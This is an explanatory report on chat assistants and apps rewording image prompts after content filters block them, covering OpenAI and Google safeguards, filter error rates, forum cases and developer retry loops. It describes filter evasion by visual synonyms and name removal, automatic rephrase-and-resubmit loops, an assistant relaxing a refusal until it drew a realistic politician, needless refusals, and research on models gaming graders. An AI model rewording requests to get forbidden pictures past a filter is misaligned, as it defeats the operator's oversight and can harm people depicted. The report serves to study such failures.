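# When chat assistants reword image requests that a content filter has blocked

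## How an image request passes from user to assistant to filter

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce pictures as well as text. The assistant, the language model that talks with the user, often writes a description of the picture, called the image prompt, and sends it to an image generator. The operator also runs content filters, automatic checks that can block the prompt or withhold the finished picture. After a rejection, the assistant can word the request more mildly and send it again. This sometimes corrects a filter's mistake and sometimes produces a picture that the operator forbids.

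In a hypothetical example, a history teacher asks an assistant for a picture of a 1916 field hospital for a worksheet. The assistant expands the one-sentence request into a paragraph describing a canvas tent, rows of stretchers, lamplight, and a nurse bent over a soldier whose bandage is soaked with blood. A filter scores the blood as graphic violence and rejects the prompt. The assistant receives a short error message that doesn't specify which detail caused the rejection. It writes a second paragraph, in which the bandage is clean and the nurse is taking a pulse. This prompt passes the filter, and the generator produces the image. The picture appears in the chat, and the teacher may never learn that an earlier prompt was rejected.

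The teacher did not mention blood. The assistant put it in, and the assistant took it out again.

### Why the assistant writes the prompt

Vague requests tend to produce poor pictures because the image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. A longer prompt leaves less to chance. *Use prompt rewriter*, a Google Cloud help page for the company's Imagen generators, gives an example that starts with an eighteen-word prompt for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. The rewriter, a language model, expands this to well over a hundred words, adding a bow tie, thick brushstrokes, a blue, yellow and green background and a dramatic shadow. The sample request is for two pictures, and each gets its own rewritten prompt, so a single request can reach the generator as two different prompts. The rewriter is on by default for the four Imagen versions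 that Google Cloud lists, and the company warns that turning it off may reduce picture quality and make the picture match the request less closely.

OpenAI's tools work in much the same way. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that the main language model automatically revises the user's prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a field named revised_prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same field for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. Developers can use this field to compare what the user typed with what the generator received, but their applications don't have to show users the difference. Google's rewriter returns the new text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words.

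OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the image generator that the company was then adding to ChatGPT, warns that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt, introduce biases and depart from what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that were not human. The bloody bandage in the field hospital is a similar addition that set off a filter, which shows that an assistant can cause a rejection by making a prompt more vivid.

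### What a filter reads, and what the policy is about

A filter can check the image prompt, pictures that the user uploads for editing, or the finished picture. A prompt check takes little computation because it runs before the generator starts, but it has to predict the picture from words alone. Uploaded pictures need a separate check because a user can submit a forbidden photograph with an innocent instruction. Checking the finished picture comes closest to what the operator cares about, but it happens last, and the picture alone does not show that it is meant for, say, a history worksheet.

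The policy is the operator's set of rules on which pictures may be made. Applying these rules takes judgment. For example, an operator might allow wounds in a historical scene but forbid gore for its own sake. A filter is a separate program that estimates, from the material it reads, whether a picture would break the rules. Many filters produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking begins.

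When the estimate doesn't match the policy, the filter can make two kinds of error. In a wrongful block, or false positive, it rejects a request whose picture the policy allows. In a miss, it accepts a forbidden picture or request. Recall is the share of forbidden pictures that the filter catches, so a filter with a recall of 95% misses one forbidden picture in twenty. Recall doesn't measure wrongful blocks, so a filter that rejected everything would have perfect recall.

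The DALL·E 3 system card shows that a prompt flagged as unsafe can still produce a safe picture. OpenAI wanted a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to recognize "racy" pictures, meaning nudity and sexual content. To get training data, the company ran prompts through a text moderation tool and labeled each picture according to the verdict on its prompt. Some of the flagged prompts had produced safe pictures, so the classifier learned from wrong labels, which caused much of its error. On one test set, the first version caught 88.9% of the racy pictures and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the harmless ones. Better tuning reduced the wrongful flags to 16.9%. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that examined the pictures themselves. Wrongful flags fell to 9.6%, while the share of racy pictures it caught barely changed, at 87.4%.

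Misses had a different cause. OpenAI also kept a set of 64 offensive pictures, many of them objectionable only in one small area. The first classifier caught one of these (1.6%). The final version, which was trained on specially made composites and examined three overlapping crops of each picture, caught 50 (78.1%).

Improvements like these reduce both kinds of error, but more often an operator has to accept more of one to reduce the other. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025), which covers the image generation that succeeded DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, reports the effect of adding refusals by the chat model to the other safeguards. The score for avoiding unsafe results rose from 0.955 to 0.971, while the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.941 to 0.856. Read as shares, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, and needless refusals rose from about 6% to about 14%. The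 assistant's own caution caused this rise, which is large for the safety gained.

How often a rejection is a mistake depends on something else as well, namely how many of the incoming requests are forbidden in the first place. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a filter has a recall of 95% and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted requests, and that 100 requests in 10,000 are forbidden:

- The filter catches 95 forbidden requests and misses 5.
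- It wrongly blocks 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198.
- Of its 293 rejections, 198 are therefore wrongful, or about two in three.

The filter classifies 98% of all requests correctly, yet most of the requests it blocks are permitted. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were forbidden, the same filter would correctly block 950 requests and wrongly block 180, so only about one block in six would be a mistake. An assistant that knows only that a filter blocked a request therefore cannot tell whether the request was forbidden. The number of wrongful blocks can also be large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. One wrongful block for every thousand images would come to 4 million a week.

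### Five layers in 2023

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on Azure on March 4, 2026, and *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (The Next Web, 2026) gave May 12 as the date OpenAI would retire it. This report still describes the model's safeguards because OpenAI counted rewriting among them.

Besides filtering the training data, OpenAI listed five layers of safeguards. First, ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt. Second, classifiers examined the messages between ChatGPT and the user. Third, blocklists caught particular words in a range of categories. Fourth, in "prompt transformations", ChatGPT rewrote the submitted text both to get better pictures and to make the prompt comply with the rules, for instance by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects generically. Fifth, image classifiers could block the finished picture.

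The fourth layer gave the assistant a role in enforcement. A user who asked for a named politician might get a picture of an unnamed person in a suit. OpenAI counted this as a success in its tests, which measured whether the system either refused such prompts or changed them so that no public figure appeared in the picture. Deleting a name did not reliably keep public figures out. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, and an early version of the model occasionally drew such people when nobody had named them. The company responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and a filter on the output.

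Nor was the rewriting a separate, strictly controlled program. OpenAI steered it at launch through the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives an assistant. In tests of how well rewritten prompts followed its guidelines on depicting varied groups of people, the tuned instructions scored 64.0, against 60.8 for the untuned ones. A second rewriting by another language model would have raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI left it out at first to keep the system simple and fast. (The scores have meaning only relative to one another.)

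DALL·E 3 also retried on its own when its output classifier detected a racy picture. The system resubmitted the prompt with a special flag, which made the generator use the classifier to steer the new picture away from whatever had triggered it. OpenAI built this for innocent prompts that happened to produce suggestive pictures. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%. Unlike an assistant that softens a phrase, the retry kept the prompt's wording and changed how the picture was generated.

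### The arrangement in 2026

In 2025 the assistant and the image generator became less distinct. DALL·E was a separate model, whereas OpenAI describes the 4o image generator as natively embedded within ChatGPT. The chat model could still refuse a request, and separate safeguards could still block the prompt or the output.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the next version of this scheme. In the first stage, called "upstream refusals", safety classifiers evaluate the request before it goes to the image model, and the system refuses it if they find a violation. Once a request reaches the image system, a second model monitors it. OpenAI trained this model, which handles both text and images, to reason about content policies. The monitor can stop a request at two points. In "input blocking", it checks all the text and images that the generation tool receives. In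 "output blocking", it checks the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI uses "upstream" and "downstream" to describe positions relative to the image generator. The term "downstream filter" is relative to the assistant and means any check that comes after the assistant and examines the image prompt, the input images or the finished picture. Input blocking and output blocking both fit this definition. Upstream refusals fit it if the classifiers read the prompt the assistant wrote, but OpenAI refers only to "the request", which could equally mean the user's message.

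Whether rewording can affect a filter's decision depends on what the filter checks. The assistant cannot affect a check on the user's message, because it cannot change what the user has typed. A check on the image prompt evaluates the assistant's text, so each new wording is evaluated afresh. Rewording affects a check on the finished image only to the extent that it changes the picture. In the field hospital case, the clean bandage changed both the prompt and the picture, leaving less in either for a filter to flag.

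The Images 2.0 card no longer lists prompt transformation as a layer, but the model now does something similar itself. Its "thinking mode" reasons and uses tools before generating an image, and OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones so that fewer forbidden images reach the filters.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated September 8, 2026, five months later, describes the same three stations with some changes. Language models now carry out the upstream policy checks, and the monitor's training covers the intent behind a prompt as well as the content rules. The system also analyzes uploaded images together with the prompt to catch malicious edits. For example, a photograph of a politician and a request to add a hospital bed are each harmless alone, but together they can create a false report of an illness. OpenAI cautions that the automated policy labels in its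 evaluations may contain errors, so the evaluations only approximate how well the filters follow the policy.

Some enforcement happens after the conversation. For biological risks, OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. These reviews can consider a whole series of attempts, whereas a filter may judge each prompt by itself.

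OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it that covers safeguards and safety evaluations, so the details given for 2.0 and 2.5 may not all apply to it.

### Three ways to reword a request

The assistant's first paragraph about the field hospital was an advance rewrite, a change made before any filter has rejected the request. After the rejection, the assistant made an automatic retry, in which the assistant or the application changes the prompt and resubmits it without asking. It would have been an offered alternative if the assistant had told the teacher about the rejection, proposed a scene without blood and waited for an answer.

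The teacher's case is easy because a picture of a nurse taking a pulse breaks no plausible rule, and the blood was probably permissible to begin with. But a rejection followed by a second attempt in milder words would look the same in the logs if it had produced a picture that the operator forbids. When does rewording correct a request, and when does it get a forbidden picture past the filter?

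## What assistants and applications do after a rejection

After a rejection, the assistant can report the failure and stop, offer an alternative, or retry automatically. Sometimes the application built around it resends the request instead.

An offered alternative differs from an automatic retry in who decides to try again and in what the user learns about it. These usually go together, but they don't have to. In the field hospital example, the assistant could reword the request to show a clean bandage, deliver the picture, and tell the teacher that it had removed some blood after a rejection. The teacher would know about the change but would have had no say in it. Conversely, an app could offer a "try again" button that sends reworded text the user never sees.

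Asking the user before rewording a blocked request helps them get the right picture. The teacher might not mind a picture without blood, or might feel that a clean bandage spoils the lesson. Asking does much less to enforce the operator's rules, because a user who wants a forbidden picture will agree to a second attempt.

Most of the evidence on what happens in practice is forum posts, plus a few tests by journalists. The posts are anecdotes, mainly from annoyed people. People whose second prompt went through had little reason to post, and those whose assistant retried silently may not have known. The posts can show that a particular way of handling rejections exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

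### When the assistant proposes and the user decides

In early April 2025, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4o image generation in ChatGPT, a reporter asked it for a cartoon of Donald Trump. According to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, ChatGPT replied that it could not create or edit images of real people, including public figures, but offered a "fictional or stylized character" instead. The reporter then asked for someone close to Trump but not identical, and got Trump with a slightly wider face. After a few more requests, ChatGPT had turned the cartoon into a realistic picture of him falling down steps, which the reporter thought a bad actor could easily pass off as news. CBC News described much the same sequence that month, in which ChatGPT declined to depict real politicians, proposed a "fictional" version, and produced a recognizable person.

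Taken literally, ChatGPT's offer was harmless, since an invented character doesn't depict a real person. The reporter chose to ask for a near-likeness, and the generator produced one. Responsibility for the result is therefore shared among the assistant that suggested the approach, the user who took it further, and whatever checks let the pictures through.

The first refusal may also not have come from a filter. ChatGPT worded it as its own decision and mentioned no separate filter, so the test may show an assistant relaxing its own caution rather than a reworded prompt getting past a downstream filter. The policy may not have forbidden the first cartoon either. OpenAI had just loosened its rules, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that public figures could now opt out of being depicted, whereas a blanket restriction had applied before. If that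 rule covered the request, ChatGPT refused a cartoon that OpenAI allowed. The realistic accident is harder to defend because people could mistake it for a news photograph, so ChatGPT may have wrongly refused the first request and wrongly allowed the last one.

Forum users more often describe the opposite: the assistant proposes a milder version of something innocent, and the filter rejects that too. In *Content policy issues with prompts*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum whose last post dates from November 2023, a user complained that ChatGPT offered to fix rejected prompts although it couldn't identify the fault. The user posted one that ChatGPT had written, a portrait of a cheerful entertainer turned wasteland warlord, which kept the name of a film series the user had mentioned earlier. The user suspected that the name was the problem. ChatGPT guessed that it was the description of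 the face or the post-apocalyptic theme, so a correction based on that guess would have left the name in place.

In *TO OPENAI*, a complaint posted on the same forum in about spring 2025, a user replying to Amara described asking ChatGPT for image prompts that complied with the guidelines. ChatGPT would write one, offer to draw it, and then say that the prompt violated the guidelines, but it couldn't explain why.

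Other companies' assistants have the same problem as OpenAI's. In *AI censorship*, a thread on the forum of the animation software company Reallusion that apparently dates from early 2026, a graphic novelist wanted a scene in which a child is bullied, no rougher than in an ordinary Hollywood film. Gemini proposed a more indirect version, which Google's image model rejected. Microsoft's Copilot then supplied a script that it described as safer, but that was blocked as well.

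A forum member in the 2023 thread suggested that OpenAI hadn't trained ChatGPT on how the filters work, because ChatGPT takes no part in their decisions. This is an opinion, but it fits the separation between assistant and filter that OpenAI describes in its system cards. An assistant that has the published policy but not the filter's verdict can only guess whether a reworded request will pass, so it may propose an acceptable picture that the filter still blocks.

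*The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a thread on Google's AI developer forum from around the end of 2025, shows that such guesses can be of little use. A developer who posts as Katje had built an app that redraws fictional characters from reference pictures. When Google's service withheld a picture, it returned only the code IMAGE_OTHER. Katje had added an "Analyze" button, which asks a language model to examine the failed prompt and propose changes. The user chooses to press the button and can read the proposals before trying any of them, so the app is offering an alternative and giving the user unusually full information about it.

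The information was mostly speculation. For a picture of a woman laughing, the analysis suggested that her invented name might belong to a real athlete and that the filter might take her pose for distress. Katje told the app to leave out names, but the errors continued. For a sheet showing the same character from four sides, the analysis listed four probable causes, including her clothes and a possible resemblance to a celebrity. But the reference picture was AI-generated, and the app had accepted characters in far less clothing. By then it had produced more than 300 of these sheets, with about 95% of the pictures accepted. It kept failing on this one, although two of Katje's other apps with different instructions accepted the same picture. Something about the combination of picture and instructions triggered the block, but the analysis did not identify it.

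### When the application retries on its own

Developers have openly described building retries, usually because they were asking other developers for help. In the thread *Weird safety system catch when generating image*, one developer was making a game in which a GPT model described each scene and an image model illustrated it. The image model had rejected a description of a museum full of clockwork machines, with a message that the text might not be allowed. The thread is undated, but a reply about illustrating GPT-3 stories suggests it is from 2022 or 2023.

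The developer's solution was a loop:

1. The program sends the description to the image model.
2. If an error comes back, the program gives the description to GPT and asks for a rephrased version.
3. The program sends the new version, and repeats the process if that fails too.

This worked "after a few tries, most of the time anyway". The player isn't involved and sees only the finished illustration.

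The developer never learned why the image model rejected the text. Another forum member suggested that the text was too long, since it had over 700 characters and this member believed the limit was 400. Someone else put the limit at 1,000, which would rule that explanation out. The loop's success couldn't settle the question, because rephrasing changes a text's length as well as its words. The loop also couldn't distinguish a forbidden scene from a harmless one. The program responded to every rejection in the same way, and the developer's description includes no provision for scenes that the image model was right to reject.

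The commercial motive is plainer in *DALLE3*, a June 2024 post by the developers of a product that relied on DALL·E 3. Content filters made image generation fail about 10% of the time, and users often couldn't understand why. The developers had GPT-4 rewrite the failed prompts, but this "doesn't always work", and they wanted better instructions for the rewriting. The post doesn't mention asking users before the second attempt.

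A 10% failure rate is high enough to damage a product, and if its users were mostly asking for ordinary pictures, many of those rejections were probably wrong. But the figure comes from the developers, who did not say which of the rejected requests should have been blocked. In their draft instructions, they also treated all rejections alike, telling GPT-4 to avoid a broad range of sensitive subjects whatever had caused the rejection. A prompt rewritten this way may lose many details the filter would have allowed and still contain the one that triggered it.

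Some apps let the user decide whether to retry a blocked prompt but do the rewording themselves. In *Crazy Google Censorship*, a thread on Google's developer forum from 2025 or later (it mentions the Imagen 4 generator), a developer described a comic-making app with a "PG13" button, named after the American film rating. The button rephrases a prompt to try to get it past the filter, and the user need not know what triggered the block.

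The developer tried it on a prompt that another forum member had complained about, for a portrait of a photographer on a Chicago street. The PG13 version kept nearly all the details of her appearance, clothes and surroundings, and it produced a picture. The rewording wasn't needed in that app, though, because the developer had already run the original prompt there with small variations, and all ten versions had passed. It wasn't needed in Gemini's web application either, where a third member got a picture from the original prompt.

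Accounts of successful rewording generally don't show that the new wording made the difference. Testing that requires sending the original wording again too, preferably several times, and none of the developers reports having done this systematically.

### Retries that nobody asked for

Developers create these loops deliberately, writing code that has a language model rephrase rejected prompts and then resubmits them. A consumer assistant that reworded and resubmitted a prompt on its own initiative would be different, because the user, and perhaps the operator, would not have chosen the second attempt.

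Nobody appears to have published a controlled count of reworded retries in ChatGPT, Gemini or similar products, so their frequency is unknown. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 reports how many forbidden pictures the prompt and image checks catch and says that generation stops at a block, but it gives no figures for what the assistant does next. OpenAI also documented an automatic retry for DALL·E 3, but that retry kept the prompt's wording.

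Outsiders would find it difficult to count how often assistants reword blocked requests, because they would need a record of every prompt the assistant sent, the verdict on each one and the messages the user saw. The operator can keep those records, but a tester using the ordinary product only sees a picture arrive, perhaps after a longer wait than usual, and cannot tell a slow generation from a rejection followed by a second attempt. Asking the assistant what happened is a poor substitute, because assistants explain even visible rejections badly.

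### Why an assistant might reword on its own

Unprompted rewording has at least three plausible explanations. All are hypotheses, and more than one could be true of the same assistant.

The simplest explanation for the rewording is that a rejection looks like an ordinary tool error. A chat model uses an image generator as a tool. It sends a request in a fixed format, then reads the result or error message before deciding what to do next. Most tool errors have nothing to do with policy. The request may be too long or badly formatted, or the service may be overloaded. GZERO Media's reporter hit a limit on the number of images and was told to wait about five minutes. The sensible response to such errors is to fix the problem and try again. When one of its pictures left out the Chicago street, the comic-making app reasonably did this without being told to.

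A filter's rejection arrives by the same route, sometimes under a label as vague as IMAGE_OTHER. Even a specific message can mislead. The comic app's developer once received an error that attributed a block to sensitive content in the prompt. Other pictures from the same prompt had passed, so the developer concluded that a check on the finished picture was responsible. It is partly understandable when an assistant that receives a vague or misleading message treats the block as a technical fault.

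But vague error messages can't fully explain why assistants reword blocked requests. The model behind Katje's "Analyze" button correctly identified IMAGE_OTHER as a safety or policy code, then suggested ways around the problem. It had been asked for a diagnosis, so this is weak evidence of what it would do unasked. Still, a model that recognizes a safety block may not decline to work around it, and a clearer error message helps only with recognition.

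The second hypothesis is that training rewards finishing the task. Developers improve assistants through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If attempts that end with a picture usually score better than ones that end with an apology, the model learns to keep going after a setback. That is useful when the setback is a formatting error, but unless some training tasks reward stopping, the habit may carry over to obstacles the operator put there on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes somewhat similar persistence in cases where Claude worked around restrictions on data and limits in one of its own tools. Those cases didn't involve image prompts, and they don't establish that rewards for finishing tasks were the cause.

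The third hypothesis is that an assistant may treat the filter as another grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training, and write whatever text it will accept. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will accept, and the two look identical as long as the grader is accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in a training run without safety training more often followed the grader's supposed preferences when these conflicted with those of users or developers. The paper didn't study image prompts either, but its definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks a model in use, which is close to a content filter.

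Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving an assistant the same requests and the same blocks, and changing only the error message, from a vague code to a clear statement that the policy forbids the picture. If the assistant then stopped or asked the user, confusion about the error was probably the main cause of the rewording. If it kept rewording, they could look at what it changed. An assistant aiming only to finish the task could just as well request a much tamer picture, provided the user would accept it, whereas one aiming to get past the filter has no particular reason to change the picture if the new text passes.

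## Changing the words and changing the picture

A prompt filter checks words, but the policy applies to pictures. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, and some of those pictures may break the rules while others don't. Judging a rewording therefore requires comparing the pictures that the old and new prompts tend to produce.

### Four outcomes of a rewording

Let v(p) be the share of pictures generated from prompt p that violate the policy. If 90 out of 100 pictures from p violated it, v(p) would be about 0.9. Suppose a filter rejects p, the assistant rewords it as p′, and the filter accepts p′. There are four possible outcomes.

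| v(p), rejected prompt | v(p′), accepted rewording | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Correction | An original cartoon mouse replaces a famous one |
| High | High | Forbidden picture let through | The famous mouse's name disappears, but the mouse doesn't |
| Low | Low | Repair of a wrongful block | A "shooting star" over a school becomes a "meteor" |
| Low | High | New harm | A bandit mouse loses its toy pistol and comes out as the famous mouse |

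The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the operator forbids pictures of copyrighted characters, and a parent wants a famous cartoon mouse on a birthday invitation. Nearly every picture from that prompt would show the character (v(p) is about 0.95), so the filter correctly rejects it. If the assistant then describes a mouse with its own colors, clothes and face, the rewrite is a correction, because perhaps only 2 pictures in 100 would still resemble the famous one. If the assistant merely deletes the name and describes the character closely, the new text passes the filter, but the generator may still draw the forbidden character 80 times out of 100.

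A filter can also block a harmless request by mistake. For example, a teacher asks for a shooting star above a school, and the filter blocks the request because it contains "shooting" and "school". When the assistant writes "meteor" instead, the generator draws the same night sky. Almost none of the pictures generated from either wording would break a rule.

The fourth outcome can happen when a rewording makes a prompt vaguer. Another parent asks for a mouse bandit with an eyepatch and a toy pistol. The policy allows toys, and the bandit resembles no existing character, but the filter rejects the pistol. The assistant drops the whole costume and asks for a cheerful cartoon mouse. Given so little detail, the generator defaults to the best-known cartoon mouse, and v rises from 0.02 to 0.6. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that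 two generic keywords were sometimes enough to produce a well-known character whom the prompt hadn't named.

A substantive change is a rewording that makes a different picture likely. A cosmetic change alters the text that the filter checks but leaves the likely picture the same. Writing "meteor" was cosmetic, and deleting the famous mouse's name was nearly so. Because a cosmetic change gives the user exactly the picture they asked for, it is the best remedy for a wrongful block and the worst response to a correct one.

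A simple inequality connects these terms to v. Each prompt makes some pictures more probable than others. Take any set of pictures, compare the probabilities that the two prompts will produce a picture from that set, and let d(p, p′) be the largest difference that any set gives. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) The forbidden pictures are one such set, so

|v(p′) − v(p)| ≤ d(p, p′).

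A purely cosmetic change has a d near zero, so v hardly moves. If 90% of the pictures were forbidden before, about 90% are forbidden afterward, however mild the new wording sounds. A substantive change can also leave v where it was. Swapping one copyrighted character for another produces a completely different picture with the same violation. In the field hospital example, the clean bandage changed the picture too, but if the policy allowed blood in historical scenes, v was already low and the teacher lost a detail unnecessarily.

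The operator has to decide what counts as "high". It might tolerate an accidental cartoon likeness in one picture out of 20, but not a sexual picture of a real person in one out of 10,000. Many rewordings will also only partly succeed. If one lowers v from 0.9 to 0.4, a user who generates one picture still has a 40% chance of getting a forbidden one.

### Estimating the share of forbidden pictures

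An assistant can't determine v(p) from the prompt alone. Someone has to generate pictures and judge them. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. They used two classifiers to check the pictures for nudity, violence and other offensive content.

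The classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures, but a tool that scores text for toxicity rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its scores correlated only weakly with how inappropriate the pictures were. The 39% doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers found the prompts by searching for offensive pictures. It is also somewhat inflated, since they estimated that the classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless pictures, though that error is far too small to explain the difference between the two figures. A toxicity score is a crude filter by today's standards, but the result shows that a prompt with a high v can look tame.

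Ten pictures give only a rough estimate for each prompt. Even if none of the ten is forbidden, v could be as high as 26%, since at that value all ten pictures would be clean about one time in 20.

The value of v also depends on the generator. He and colleagues gave several open generators the names of the same 50 copyrighted characters. PixArt-α drew about 25 of them recognizably, and DeepFloyd IF drew about 34. A rewording that corrects a request on one system may therefore fail on another. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that when a language model trained to make prompts safer is used with a different generator from the one in its training, its rewritten prompt can look safe and still produce a harmful picture.

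### Visual synonyms

OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3 reports that adversarial testing of early versions turned up "visual synonyms", harmless words that lead the generator to draw something the company wants to moderate. The card's only example is "red liquid" in place of "blood".

The substitution can work because a text filter is likely to associate "blood" with violence much more strongly than "red liquid", while the image generator can draw much the same thing from either phrase. A check on the finished picture examines the same red stain either way. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness in input classifiers and that a system needs several layers of protection.

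Whether the substitution is evasive depends on whether the policy allows the picture. Suppose a theater group wants a poster for a vampire comedy with fake blood on a shirt collar, and the filter blocks it even though the policy allows it. If changing "blood" to "red liquid" gets the group its poster, the rewording has corrected the filter's mistake. The same change would be evasive in a prompt for the kind of gore that the policy forbids, because it would get that picture past the filter.

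OpenAI distinguishes visual synonyms from innocent prompts that occasionally produced suggestive pictures. According to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, an earlier version of the model responded to a request for a person enjoying a picnic in a park with a muscular, almost naked man. OpenAI bases the distinction on intent, because only the person using a visual synonym wants the forbidden content.

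The measure v(p) does not depend on intent, which makes it useful for judging an assistant, whose reasons for rewording a prompt are usually unknown. If the forbidden picture reaches the user, the filter has failed to enforce the policy, whether the assistant was trying to get past the filter or just fixing what looked like a technical error. Intent still matters when an operator decides whether to suspend a user.

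### Removing the name but not the face

Replacing names was one of DALL·E 3's safeguards, and OpenAI gives three examples of how it could fail. The original prompts were for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, LeBron James as a jockey, and Nelson Mandela in a superhero suit. The rewritten prompts replaced each name with a general description of the person and kept the rest of the scene, but the early model could still draw the public figure.

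It isn't clear how often these rewordings failed, because OpenAI says only that it happened "sometimes" and gives no rates for the three prompts. The rewordings changed little besides the text of the prompt if Kim still appeared in most of the pictures, but they mostly fixed the problem if he appeared in only one out of 30.

OpenAI wanted to change the picture as well as the words. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reprints the instructions that ChatGPT followed when it wrote image prompts. ChatGPT was to describe real people in generic terms that revealed only their gender and physique, and to avoid prominent titles, so that a "president" became a "politician". It could leave a name alone if the name would appear only as text in the picture. This exception makes sense if OpenAI was concerned about the person's likeness, because a rule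 designed only to satisfy a word filter would have removed the name there too.

The rule for fictional characters was more explicit. *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the instructions, including one to replace a copyrighted character with "a specific different character" that should differ in color, hairstyle or some other defining feature. That would be a substantive change if the instruction were followed properly.

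He and colleagues tested how well this kind of rewriting works. They gave GPT-4 a copy of DALL·E's instructions, which they had obtained by prompt extraction, and had it rewrite prompts that consisted of a character's name. They then sent both versions to Playground v2.5, an open image generator. The bare names produced about 30 of the 50 characters recognizably, and the rewritten prompts produced about 14. Rewriting therefore eliminated just over half of the likenesses. (The counts are approximate because the researchers used another AI model as the judge, with an accuracy of 82.5%.)

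The researchers' Mario example helps explain the remaining likenesses. GPT-4 removed his name and called him a fictional character, but it kept his best-known features. Failed rewrites also contained more of the words that often accompany a character's name in image captions. Out of five such words per character, they included 0.67 on average, compared with 0.39 in successful rewrites.

The researchers got much better results by adding a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to leave out. When the negative prompt listed the character's name and typical features, the number of recognizable characters fell from about 14 to about 4. It steers the generator away from the forbidden likeness directly, so the result depends less on whether the rewriter can find a description that doesn't fit anyone famous.

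After adding more protections to DALL·E 3, OpenAI ran two tests. For the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts requesting public figures. OpenAI used a classifier to find faces in the pictures and GPT-4 to identify them, and people reviewed the faces that GPT-4 had labeled. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early model's pictures and in none of the launch version's.

The second test was harder. OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures, often without asking for them as openly. The launch version handled them as follows:

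- ChatGPT refused 33.8%.
- The image component, which included the output classifier, refused 29.0%.
- About 0.7% still produced a public figure.
- The remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one.

The 0.7% is low partly because the system refused nearly two-thirds of the requests. Among the requests that produced a picture, the rate was about 1.9%.

The results also don't show how much the rewriting contributed. Some of the 36.5% were probably corrections, in which a prompt that used to produce a picture of a celebrity now produced one of a stranger. But when the output classifier withheld a picture because it showed a public figure, the rewriting had failed. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 29.0% were of this kind. The Decoder's article on the card describes ChatGPT as rewriting prompts so that violations "can be bypassed", which could mean that the violation is gone or that it has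 become harder to detect.

### Borderline pictures

People disagree about whether many pictures should be allowed, though the discussion so far has treated each one as either forbidden or allowed. Schramowski and colleagues point out that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different standards. OpenAI concedes in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that separating harmful graphic violence from violence in creative, educational or documentary pictures is hard.

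An operator could deal with disagreement among reviewers by averaging their votes, but then very different prompts can have the same v. Suppose one prompt always produces pictures that half the reviewers would forbid, while another produces flagrant violations half the time and harmless pictures otherwise. Both have a v of 0.5. For the first prompt, the operator needs a clearer rule about what is allowed before trying to reword it. For the second, a better prompt or a check on the finished picture could help immediately.

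OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 counts a picture as a violation based on the consensus of ten judgments by an automated grader. Repeated grading should reduce random errors, but it can't resolve questions that the policy leaves open.

An operator can also decide to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it didn't allow users to edit realistic pictures of children, and it tuned a classifier to label people of uncertain age as children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier found 97% of the realistic children, but 20% of the pictures it labeled as realistic children showed something else. An adult who looks young may therefore be unable to edit a photograph of themselves. Rewording the request won't help, because the classifier examines the uploaded picture, not the text.

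### Consent and purpose

Some policies depend on facts that aren't visible in the picture. One example is OpenAI's 2025 opt-out rule for public figures. Willison calls it "much more permissive" than the DALL·E policy in *Introducing 4o image generation*. Joanne Jang of OpenAI explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for special protection.

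The old policy forbade a picture of Kim Jong-un with a ukulele, but the new one presumably allows it unless he has opted out. The value of v for that prompt would have dropped from high to low on the day the policy changed, even if the generator had kept drawing the same pictures.

An opt-out rule also changes the effect of removing a name. Under a general ban, replacing the name with a description at least reduced the chance of a likeness. If a filter checks for the names of people who have opted out, the same replacement prevents it from catching the request, but the generator may still draw the person.

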